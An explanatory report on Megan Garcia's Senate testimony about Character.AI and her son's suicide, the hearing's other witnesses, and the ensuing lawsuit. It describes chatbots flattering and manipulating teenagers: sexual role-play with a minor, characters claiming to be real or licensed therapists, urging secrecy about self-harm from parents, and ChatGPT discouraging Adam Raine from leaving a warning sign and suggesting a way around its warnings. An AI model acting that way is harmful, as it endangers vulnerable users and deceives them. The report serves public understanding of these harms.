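# Megan Garcia's Senate testimony on Character.AI and the death of her son

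## Character.AI, Sewell Setzer and the Senate hearing

Megan Garcia is a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, and the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at the age of 14. On September 16, 2025, she told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, under oath, that chatbots on Character.AI had sexually groomed and manipulated Sewell for months and that this led to his death. Character.AI is an app for companion chatbots, which hold ongoing personal conversations with users, often in the role of a friend, partner or fictional character. Garcia had sued the company almost a year earlier. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she claimed to be the first person in the country to bring a wrongful death suit (a civil claim that a defendant's fault caused a death) against an AI company over a suicide. Her lawyers describe the case similarly in the Tech Justice Law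 Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The testimony drew attention partly for this reason and partly because, according to Tech Policy Press, this was the first major hearing US lawmakers had held on the safety of AI chatbots.

### How a character works

A character on Character.AI is a chatbot persona, usually written by a user, and the company's language model generates its replies. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. To make a character, a user fills in a name, a description and what the app calls a definition, then keeps the character private or shares it. Users can also write a persona for themselves, which affects how characters respond to them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an early ruling in the case by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida,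 takes these details from Garcia's complaint. The complaint also alleges that a custom character depends mainly on the company's programming and training data and only partly on what its creator typed in, which matters for deciding who is responsible for its replies.

For each reply, the software combines the character's description, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and the user's newest message into one long text. The model computes a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The app shows the reply under the character's name and includes it in the text for the next turn.

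This procedure keeps the model in role without any special instruction. After sixty messages between a queen and a knight, the most likely next line is another from the queen. Affectionate messages from the user make affectionate answers more likely. Garcia alleges in her complaint that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. This is roughly what one would expect, since a person in a story normally answers yes to that question. The app's design added to the impression of a real person with dots that imitated typing while a reply was on its way and fillers such as "Uhm" in the replies.

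A sentence can mean one thing in the story and another outside it. Suppose a user plays a young traveler and the character is a wizard who lives in a forest. The user writes, "I'm lost in the woods and it's getting dark." In the game, a good reply is to follow the owls to the lantern in the wizard's window. But suppose the user is a child who really has wandered away from a campsite and typed those words because the game was already open. Then the model should stop playing the wizard and tell the child to stay put and phone a parent. The model receives the same text in both cases, and after forty messages about the wizard, it is more likely to reply with the lantern.

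Getting a character to step out of the story therefore takes separate work. A developer can train the model further so that it abandons the role when certain subjects come up, or run a second program that checks messages and blocks a reply or displays a crisis line. Both methods can fail. A filter that looks for explicit words, for example, would miss the sentence about the woods. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, told the senators that safeguards weaken as a chat goes on because the growing history pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). He was describing AI companions in general, and a developer can avoid this failure by inserting the instructions again at every turn, so his remark is not evidence of how Character.AI's software behaved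 in 2023.

### The company up to 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia's complaint, they wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, usually called Character.AI after its app. The app opened on the web about a year later. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In May 2023 the company launched a mobile app and began renting computing power from Google. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month, and by November 2024 people had downloaded it more than 10 million times.

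The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, including the whole time Sewell used it. Parents relied on that rating, including a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. She told the senators that her family would have been more cautious had they known that "the 12 plus rating wasn't actually a 12 plus rating". The exchange is in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

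On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced a deal that took both founders back to Google. Formally, Google paid the company for a non-exclusive license to its language model technology, so Character.AI could still use the technology itself. Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google, confirmed the license and the founders' return but gave no price. At the hearing a year later, however, Senator Richard Durbin said that Google had paid Shazeer $2.7 billion "to come back and work at Google".

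Most of the money then went to shareholders. Griffith and Metz, in *New AI deal*, cited two people with knowledge of the terms who said that the license fee was $3 billion, somewhat above the figure that later became standard, and that about $2.5 billion of it would buy out the company's investors and other owners. Shazeer owned 30 to 40 percent, so he stood to net between $750 million and $1 billion. Other reports gave broadly similar figures for the buyout. Fortune (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that the share price implied a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*, the company's leaders told staff that investors would get about $88 a share, about two and a half times the 2023 price.

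Durbin's version has some support. Tangermann quoted the Wall Street Journal's report that Shazeer's return was widely seen as the main reason Google paid. But Google paid the money to a company, and Shazeer probably received less than half of it.

About a fifth of the employees moved to Google with the founders. Character.AI continued operating and planned to replace its in-house models with open-source ones such as Meta's Llama. Garcia sued in October 2024, two years before the company filed for bankruptcy.

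### Sewell's last year

The fullest dated account of Sewell's use of the app is in the court ruling of May 21, 2025. The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early, and at that stage a court treats the plaintiff's allegations as true without testing them. The dates and events below are therefore the family's account, parts of which Garcia confirmed under oath.

Sewell began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023. (According to the ruling, he downloaded it that day, but the ruling also dates the mobile app to May, so he may have started on the website.) He talked with many characters, including ones that played a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly with characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months his parents saw him withdrawing. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. Later he subscribed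 to the premium version. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters and felt he had fallen in love with it.

When Durbin asked the parents what the first signs were, Garcia described the same period. Sewell lost interest in hiking and fishing, which he had loved, and in playing with his little brothers. His grades fell and he got in trouble for his behavior at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

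On February 23, 2024, Sewell's parents took away his phone, planning to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it on February 28 and died that day, shortly after a last exchange with a character. The ruling misprints the year as 2025. Reports including Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) give the correct year.

The order of events fits Garcia's belief that the app caused Sewell's decline, but doesn't prove it. One of the expert witnesses told the senators that withdrawal and falling grades are also ordinary signs of depression. A boy who was becoming depressed for other reasons might have turned to the app more and more. The therapist's mistake shows how little information the adults around Sewell had, since they could see him changing but could not see his conversations on the app.

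### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism met on a Tuesday afternoon for an hour and 42 minutes. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing. Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Two other Republicans and three other Democrats attended. The day before the hearing, *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, had just opened an investigation of seven chatbot providers, including Character.AI.

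Hawley swore in five witnesses and gave each five minutes to speak before questions. Three of them, Jane Doe, Garcia and Matthew Raine, were parents. Doe, who was also suing Character.AI, had never spoken publicly about the case before. Garcia spoke second. Raine, from California, was the father of Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. The other two witnesses were Torney and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association.

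No company testified. Hawley said the subcommittee had invited company representatives and that he had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or send someone. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, the lawmakers said the companies had declined. Hawley named only Meta, so it is unclear from the transcript whether Character.AI was invited. Senator Marsha Blackburn addressed Character.AI by name, read out an office phone number and told the companies to call with their side of the story.

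In an NPR report on the hearing, which The Public's Radio carried, a Character.AI spokesperson offered the parents sympathy and listed what the company had added in the past year, including a separate version for users under 18 and a feature that gives parents some insight into their children's use. The spokesperson also pointed to notices in every chat that a character is not a real person. The past year's additions came after Sewell's death, so they provide little information about the product he used.

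The witnesses spoke under oath, which gives their testimony some weight. But nobody cross-examined them, every senator who spoke was sympathetic, and the companies had no one at the table to dispute a date or produce a fuller chat log.

### How many teenagers use these chatbots

Senators repeated two statistics from Torney, who said that "three in four teens are already using AI companions" and that "only 37 percent of parents know that their kids are using AI". Durbin asked to hear both numbers again. Senator Katie Britt later combined them, as if three in four children used companions and only 37 percent of parents knew.

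The two figures come from different surveys and should not be paired this way. The first, given as 72 percent in Torney's written testimony, is the share of teenagers who "have used" an AI companion, which NPR reported as meaning at least once. It comes from a nationally representative survey that Common Sense Media published in 2025. More than half of teenagers used one a few times a month or more, which Torney calls regular use in the written testimony. The 37 percent comes from a Common Sense survey published in 2024 about generative AI (software that produces text or images) at home and at school. Torney wrote that "only 37% of their parents know their teen is using AI", where "their" refers to teenagers who report using AI chatbots. This figure covers homework help as well as companionship, and seems to exclude parents whose children do not use AI. The hearing therefore produced no figure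 for how many parents knew about companion chatbots in particular.

The term "companion" is also broad. Torney testified that ChatGPT counts as one when a person uses it for emotional support, so the 72 percent figure is not the share of teenagers who use apps like Character.AI, let alone the share in a situation like Sewell's. A narrower result from the 2025 survey is closer to what the parents described. Roughly one teenager in three used these chatbots for social interaction or relationships, including role-played friendships and romances. A more recent study by Aura, a digital-safety company, found nearly the same proportion.

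## What Garcia and two other parents told the senators

Garcia spoke to the subcommittee and gave it a longer written statement with filings from her lawsuit attached. Some of her claims come directly from Sewell's chat logs and others from podcast interviews with one of Character.AI's founders. Her most serious claims, about what the company intended, are conclusions she drew from the logs and the interviews.

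### Romantic partners and a licensed therapist

Garcia said that Sewell's companion chatbot was "programmed to engage in sexual role play", presented itself as a romantic partner, and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. The chat logs support most of this, but the character that claimed to be a therapist was separate from the romantic one, and Garcia described them as a single chatbot. The May 2025 ruling, which she attached to her statement, reproduces romantic and sexual exchanges with two *Game of Thrones* characters, one of which asked Sewell to stay faithful to it and ignore other women.

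Therapist characters were popular on the app at the time. In *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, Metz (2023) described one called Psychologist, which had received 30 million messages by early July 2023. A clinical psychologist told Metz this was worrying because a psychologist is by definition a trained professional and the chatbot almost certainly was not.

The word "programmed" is harder to support. Garcia's lawyers stated in a September 2025 brief that Sewell had created characters that produced explicit messages. In October 2024, Character.AI told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies and that the most graphic ones were his edits. No court has decided whether that is true. Edited replies would also have influenced later ones, so working out how much of the material came from Sewell and how much from the software would require the full logs.

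Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Garcia why companies would send children such messages. Garcia answered that they do it for engagement, because teenagers are curious about sex and the subject keeps them in conversations that last four hours. This motive is plausible, but she offered no company document showing it.

### What happened when he mentioned suicide

Garcia said that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help. Confirming this would require the full chat logs, and the public has seen only part of them.

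One exchange in the ruling complicates it a little. Sewell tells a character "I won't", says he will keep living, and asks it not to hurt itself "either". That word suggests the character had just asked him not to hurt himself. If so, the character did discourage self-harm, but as his girlfriend in the story, and it next asked for his loyalty. In the quoted lines, it doesn't direct him to a real person.

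Garcia also said that the platform had no mechanism to protect Sewell or notify an adult. The part about notifying an adult fits the company's account of when it added its feature for parents. The broader claim needs a small correction, because Metz found that in July 2023, while Sewell was using the app, the website displayed a reminder at the top of the screen that everything characters say is made up. That notice might help a user who is confused about what a character is, but it doesn't protect a user who is in danger.

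### The last exchange and the missing messages

Garcia testified that on his last night, Sewell asked a character, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" It answered, "Please do, my sweet king." The ruling quotes the same words, apart from punctuation, and the two messages before them, in which Sewell promised to come home and the character asked him to do so as soon as possible.

None of the four messages mentions death. Readers who know what followed take "home" to mean dying, but within the story it means a lover coming back. A model continuing that story would produce much the same reply whichever meaning the boy had in mind, so the exchange is weak evidence that the software deliberately encouraged him to die. It is much better evidence for Garcia's complaint about safeguards, because nothing interrupted the role-play for a 14-year-old who, by her account, had already talked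 about suicide.

Garcia said that her lawyers had read the other messages Sewell wrote in those minutes, but that she had not been allowed to because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. She said no parent should be told that a child's final words belong to a corporation.

A brief that her lawyers filed eight days before the hearing confirms part of this. They describe a message Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died and call it "the most significant evidence to date", but the message is blacked out in the public copy. Companies in a lawsuit can often hand over documents on the condition that only the other side's lawyers read them, which would explain how Garcia's lawyers knew what the message said and she did not. The source here for the trade-secret argument is Garcia's testimony. It is hard to see what a competitor would learn from Sewell's last message,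 though a company might reasonably worry that thousands of pages of logs would help a competitor study its model.

### What the founder said in interviews

Garcia used remarks by Noam Shazeer to show the company's aims. The best known is that Character.AI would replace "your mom" rather than Google. She told the senators he had "joked" about this, but her written statement said he had "bragged". Her footnote leads to a Sunday Times podcast from February 2023, Times Tech's *Character.ai's Noam Shazeer*, which has the line in its subtitle. Shazeer repeated it to Bloomberg that spring. According to Metz, he introduced it as a joke and quickly added, "We don't want to replace anybody's mom." So Garcia's spoken version is the accurate one. The joke suggests Shazeer saw his product more as company for people than as a search tool, but it is poor evidence of a plan to separate children from their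 mothers.

The context better supports Garcia's use of the remark about speed. It comes from No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer* (2023), a podcast interview published the day before Sewell began using the app. A host asked why Google had not released LaMDA. Shazeer guessed that large companies worry about products "that can say anything" and weigh the risk against what they stand to gain, and he said a startup could move faster. Asked next how Character.AI began, he said that he and De Freitas had decided to build it and "launch as fast as we can". Garcia did not distort his remark by connecting speed with risk, because he had just been talking about risk himself.

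In an August 2025 motion, supported by Shazeer's sworn declaration, his lawyers wrote that he left Google to show how popular and useful the technology could be in an entertainment app, and that safety concerns and Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" the decision. Garcia's lawyers replied that he had co-written a 2022 paper on LaMDA that named safety as the first challenge in building such a model. The paper shows that he knew about the risks, but not that he left to escape Google's precautions. Garcia's statement that "the goal was never safety" goes beyond anything he said in public.

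Her claim that the company designed its chatbots to create emotional dependence is also an inference, but it has some support. She pointed to humanlike mannerisms, constant validation, and a memory that captures a child's psychological profile. Ten months before Sewell died, Shazeer, the company's chief executive, said on No Priors that many people used the app because they were "lonely or troubled" and had nobody to talk to, and he called its use for emotional support and relationships "just terrific". So he knew about these attachments and welcomed them, but he was speaking about users in general, never mentioned children, and said that the aim was to let people decide what the product was good for. He also said that the company still wanted to work on memory, which does not fit well with the sophisticated profiling Garcia described, at least for the spring of 2023.

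In the same interview, Shazeer put average use at about two hours a day, close to the figure of more than two hours that Garcia gave the senators. He specified that his number covered only people who had sent a message that day. Someone who opened the app once a week would count on only one day in seven, so the average for all users must have been lower.

### What Garcia asked of Congress

Senator Britt asked each witness for the one thing that would make a difference, and Garcia named three. She wanted rules to stop companies from releasing products before testing them properly for children. She wanted companies to disclose their research, because "they know what these companies are doing, we don't" ("they" apparently meant the companies themselves). She also wanted age verification that goes beyond asking for a date of birth, to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. She did not think the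 technology in its current form was safe for children.

Garcia's written statement has a longer list of requests. She asked Congress to protect state product liability law, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from a defective design or a missing warning. She also asked it to prohibit "romantic or sensual" output to children, require crisis protocols, give parents access to their children's data, make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children, and keep investigating the industry.

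Klobuchar asked Garcia whether parents should have a right to know that their children are using a chatbot and whether the conversations indicate danger, and Garcia said yes. When asked whether Congress should preempt state regulation of AI, meaning override it with federal law, she said no. This mattered to Garcia in practice because her suit depended on state law.

After the hearing, Garcia answered further questions from Senator Cory Booker in a document the Senate Judiciary Committee published. She said a company that cannot show before launch that its product does not facilitate death and violence should not launch it, and one that has already launched should recall it. She argued that companies already have tools to detect prompts that might infringe copyright and could apply them to self-harm, but have had no legal reason to do so. She also said developers should alert rescue services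 in a crisis, and parents too if their accounts are linked. She supported a ban on forced arbitration for children. She thought parental controls intervene too late, after a company has already decided how the product will behave.

Some of these proposals conflict. At the hearing Garcia wanted to keep under-18s off chatbots altogether, but in her written answers she would require verifiable parental consent for minors to use products that nobody has independently found safe for them. Only the second proposal would let a 16-year-old use such a chatbot with his parents' approval. She also wanted developers to store nothing about a user's mental health. A system that follows this rule could catch an explicit statement of distress when a teenager makes it, but it would have trouble noticing that he was getting a little worse every week.

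### Jane Doe

Jane Doe's son, who is alive, downloaded Character.AI in 2023. Within months, she testified, he was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds, and had begun to harm himself. The family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media accounts. By the time of the hearing, he had spent six months in residential treatment under constant monitoring.

Hawley displayed parts of the chats on posters. In one, a character told the boy that it had hurt itself and that this had felt good for a moment. When he said he would show his injuries to his parents, a character advised against it and said his parents did not sound like people who would care. Doe added that characters had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She said he had never harmed himself before and that the first injuries she noticed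 dated from the same time as the first of these chats. A change that coincides with particular messages is better evidence of influence than a general decline over a year, but the senators saw only excerpts of the conversation.

Much of Doe's testimony concerned arbitration, private dispute resolution that a contract can require in place of a public court. Character.AI argued that her son had accepted its terms at 15, and that those terms sent the case to arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Doe's prepared remarks described this cap, which limits what a family could win and is not an offer to settle. Hawley, however, described it as an offer of "100 bucks", and Doe agreed with that description when he asked. Other senators repeated it, and the headline of *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* (Belanger, 2025) refers to a $100 payout.

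She told the senators that the company then refused to take part in the arbitration it had demanded. In later answers, also published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she specified that the company had delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and had made her son give a deposition, in which it questioned him for no more than ten minutes. The arbitrator eventually found the clause unenforceable against him, and the case went back to court after about ten months.

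### Matthew Raine

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which has no cast of fictional characters, and his parents thought of it as a study tool. His father testified that within months it went from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach." The family found the conversations on Adam's phone after his death. In the exchange his father considered decisive, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of what he was planning for his family to find, so that someone would stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." His father believes a different answer would have saved him.

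He also gave the hearing its most quoted number. Over six months, he said, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine attributed the count to the family's own "analysis of the chats". It comes to about seven mentions a day, which shows how much of the conversation was about suicide, but it does not measure encouragement. A message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and Klobuchar noted from Raine's written testimony that ChatGPT had referred Adam to one several times. Chatbots also tend to write much longer messages than their users, which may explain part of the six-to-one ratio. The quotations are stronger evidence than the total, as is Raine's later account of how ChatGPT suggested a way around the warnings and then carried on.

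In response to the hearing, an OpenAI spokesperson said in NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* that the company was building a system to predict whether a user is over 18, and would give the teenage version to anyone it was unsure about. The spokesperson also said parental controls would arrive by the end of the month. They did, but Raine was not reassured, and cited a Washington Post writer who had bypassed them within minutes. In November 2025, in its formal answer to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, saying that he had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

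### How the three accounts compare

When Durbin asked about early signs, all three parents described a son who withdrew. They did not know then that a chatbot was involved. Doe's son and Sewell shut themselves in their rooms. Adam used to sit and talk with his father in the hot tub several nights a week, but he avoided him for the last month or so of his life, and Raine thought his son was angry with him.

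The same pattern appeared with a role-play app and a general assistant, which suggests that fictional characters are not the whole problem. But three families are very few, and these three did not come to the hearing independently. All were suing, and the Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia and Doe and helped file the Raines' complaint. The two mothers' written answers share much of the same text, and the same two lawyers signed both, so their agreement there should count as one opinion.

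The parents asked for different things. Garcia wanted minors kept off chatbots. Doe, who said she was not against AI, wanted safety testing, third-party certification before release, and access to the courts. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He questioned whether young people needed AI companionship at all, but he also thought age limits would not fully solve the problem, since he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. He believed OpenAI could block such conversations because ChatGPT already refused to discuss some politically sensitive topics.

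### The expert witnesses

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media presented evidence that did not come from a lawsuit. His organization, working with Stanford Medicine, had set up test accounts for fictional 14-year-olds and used them to talk to chatbots about suicide and eating disorders. He named Meta and Character.AI as the worst companies, but nearly all the results he described concerned Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Even when testers referred to suicide in obvious terms, only about one conversation in five produced appropriate help. Meta AI also raised suicide plans and disordered eating again, unprompted, in later conversations. Torney said that when Common Sense shared its findings, it heard only from Meta's crisis communications team.

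The usual objection to tests like these is that adults wrote the prompts to make the product fail. Meta had similarly called the scenario in a Wall Street Journal investigation of sexual conversations with its chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is fair when test results are used to estimate how often real teenagers get such replies. It is less convincing as a defense of the replies themselves, because a plain statement that one is about to kill oneself is not a far-fetched prompt. More outside testing would help settle the matter, but Torney (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that the platforms' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for outside testers.

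Mitch Prinstein drew on developmental psychology to address how months of such conversations could affect a teenager, which Torney's tests could not show. He explained that around puberty, the brain becomes unusually sensitive to social feedback, while the regions that help a person stop are still maturing. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything provides a lot of that feedback, but no practice with the small conflicts and misunderstandings that teach people empathy and compromise. He told Britt that the quality of adolescent relationships predicts health, salary and mortality 40 years later, and that time spent with a chatbot can displace time with other people.

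The research he cited concerns relationships between humans. It doesn't establish that chatbots displace enough of those relationships to cause the same harm, and a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot at midnight may not be giving up time with a friend. When Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein said that psychologists "need desperately more research", because AI had only just started.

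## Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google

In October 2024, Garcia sued in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida on behalf of herself and Sewell's estate. Her complaint ran to 126 pages (Miller and Lennett, 2024, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*), and she amended it that November. The case settled before trial, so the closest a court came to judging her arguments was the May 2025 ruling on the motions to dismiss, which decided only which claims she could try to prove.

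### The claims

Garcia (2024) sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet, though she later dropped Alphabet from the case. Her main legal theory was strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to show that a product defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. She said the app was defectively designed because it imitated people, did not confirm users' ages, and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. She also said the company had failed to warn families of dangers it knew about.

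Her negligence claim covered much of the same conduct but depended on whether the defendants had taken reasonable care. The wrongful death claim was based on the same alleged failures. Under Florida's consumer protection law, she claimed that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people or posed as licensed therapists. She also sued for unjust enrichment, over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, and for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her claim of negligence per se relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16.

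### Why Google was a defendant

Google did not make or distribute the app, and it argued that investing in Character.AI and selling it computing services did not make Google responsible for the company's product. Garcia responded with two theories of Google's liability, and Judge Anne Conway allowed both to proceed.

The first theory was that Google had supplied a component. In Florida, the maker of a part can be liable for the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial role in building the part into the product and this made the product's design defective. Conway wrote in the order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA would not be enough, since Google had made that technology public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and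 AI technology directly, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The chips seem to be the weaker part of this argument, because renting out a processor doesn't involve deciding how a character talks.

The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of the company's language models. Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. She also noted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to the startup, unlike Twitter in a Supreme Court case, which had offered terrorists only the services it offered everyone. Still, knowing that people may read too much into a language model is not the same as knowing that a particular app is defective, and Garcia would have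 needed further evidence at trial that Google knew the app was.

Google also mattered as a defendant because it could pay a judgment. Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal that took Character.AI's founders back to Google had left behind "a shell of a company". If so, she might collect very little from Character.AI alone.

The founders also objected that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia replied that they had controlled the company so completely that it was not really separate from them. Conway let her gather evidence on this and allowed the founders to renew the objection after 90 days. Shazeer did so in an August 2025 motion, with a sworn account of why he left Google.

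### What survived the May 2025 ruling

Conway dismissed one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to rewrite it. In Florida, this claim normally requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. The conduct in this case had happened through Sewell's devices, and Garcia had not been there.

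The other claims went forward, some narrowly. The unjust enrichment claim against Google survived only on the allegation that Google had direct access to Sewell's data. The negligence per se claim survived because neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity under the statute. The deceptive practices claim survived because Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, though Conway noted that she had never alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed.

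Negligence also requires a legal duty, and the defendants said they owed Sewell none. Under Florida law, a person is not usually responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was a substitute for custody, but cited no authority for this. Conway relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it. She found that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a risk that they were in a position to control.

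### Was the app a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, typically objects such as cars, chairs and water heaters. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For instance, they have rejected claims that a violent video game was a defective product because it inspired a killing. Character.AI argued that its app was a service.

Conway drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI's app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the missing age checks and reporting tools or the human mannerisms, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app".

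This distinction would have been hard to apply at trial. An age check is clearly design, but a character's "Uhm" is both a design choice and a word in a message, and Sewell encountered the design mostly by reading messages. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." Taken literally, that reasoning would cover almost anything an app displays, since some design decision always makes it possible. Garcia's case would have been stronger if it had focused on failures that do not depend on what any particular message said. Her lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), went further and described the core issue as whether the language model itself was defective.

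### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, agreed and called the ruling a mistake. According to another AEI article, the company argued that courts had repeatedly dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide, and that Garcia's demands would interfere with the right of millions of other users to receive what characters wrote.

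Conway agreed that Character.AI could defend its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared characters to figures in video games and to people on social media without explaining the relevant similarities.

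The best argument for protecting chatbot output starts with its value to the reader. Someone who asks a character about grief gets sentences that convey ideas, and being written by a program doesn't make them less useful to him. If such sentences had no protection, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor, and users would have no First Amendment objection. People also make expressive choices when they train the model or write a character's description.

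The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody at Character.AI chose what a character told Sewell, whereas a novelist chooses every line. Probably nobody at the company saw the messages until much later. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which posts those are. She contrasted this with an algorithm that removes posts supporting a position the owners themselves have decided to exclude. Conway relied on Barrett's question and thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language model's decisions.

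*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". She spent about five pages of a 49-page order on whether the output was speech, which is short for a question no court had settled. But she did not decide against the company, and a later ruling with more evidence could have gone either way. FIRE also notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The defendants' lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to MTSU, a university reference site on the First Amendment.

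A ruling that chatbot output is speech would not necessarily have ended the case. The claims about age checks and misleading customers might have survived, because failing to check ages is not speech and the First Amendment gives little protection to businesses that mislead customers about what they sell. The claims about what characters wrote to Sewell would have been much more likely to fail.

### What a trial would have had to decide

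Garcia would have had to prove that the app was a legal cause of Sewell's death, which Conway had only assumed. This meant showing that he would probably have lived if the company had designed the app differently or given a proper warning, and that his suicide was a foreseeable enough result of the design for the company to be held responsible. The app did not have to be the only cause.

Garcia would have relied heavily on the dates, since by her account Sewell became withdrawn soon after he started using the app. He wrote in his journal that he and one of its characters became very depressed when they were apart, and his last messages on the day he died were to that character. She could also have argued that the company knew people formed strong attachments to characters, which would make harm to a lonely 14-year-old foreseeable.

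The defense could have cited his diagnosis, since mental illness increases the risk of suicide with or without a chatbot. It could also have cited his therapist's view that social media was to blame, the loss of his phone five days before his death, the dispute over who wrote some of the messages, and the exchange in which a character seems to have discouraged self-harm.

Most of this evidence can support either side. Sewell was diagnosed after he had been using the app for months, so the app could have contributed to his illness. His distress without the phone might have been a reaction to being punished or a sign of how dependent he had become. A jury would have needed the full chat logs, his medical records and testimony about his life before April 2023. It would also have needed expert testimony on whether companion chatbots can raise a teenager's risk of suicide, a subject on which psychologists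 had little research.

The answer on causation could have differed between claims. For failure to warn, Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app had she known the danger. This is believable, since she did take away his phone over other problems. But she might never have seen a warning that appeared only inside the app, so the jury would have had to consider what kind of warning the company owed and to whom. For defective design, the jury would have had to consider what a safer app would have changed. An age check might have kept Sewell out, or he might have got around it.

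### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, court filings disclosed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four other families' cases. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) confirms the date and says that the suits involved the suicides of two teenagers as well as other injuries. (Some later reports misdate the settlement to 2025. In early January of that year, the defendants had not yet filed their motions to dismiss.)

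The parties settled in principle, meaning they agreed to end the cases but still had to complete the final terms. Fortune (2026) found no details of the terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement amounts and how the defendants would divide them are undisclosed.

It is unclear whether the parties completed the agreement. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that the five cases were in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that Conway dismissed Garcia's case that January but gave the parties time to finalize the deal. Courts often close a case this way once they hear of a settlement, so the dismissal does not show that anyone signed final terms or received money.

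The settlement left the questions about speech and causation undecided. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

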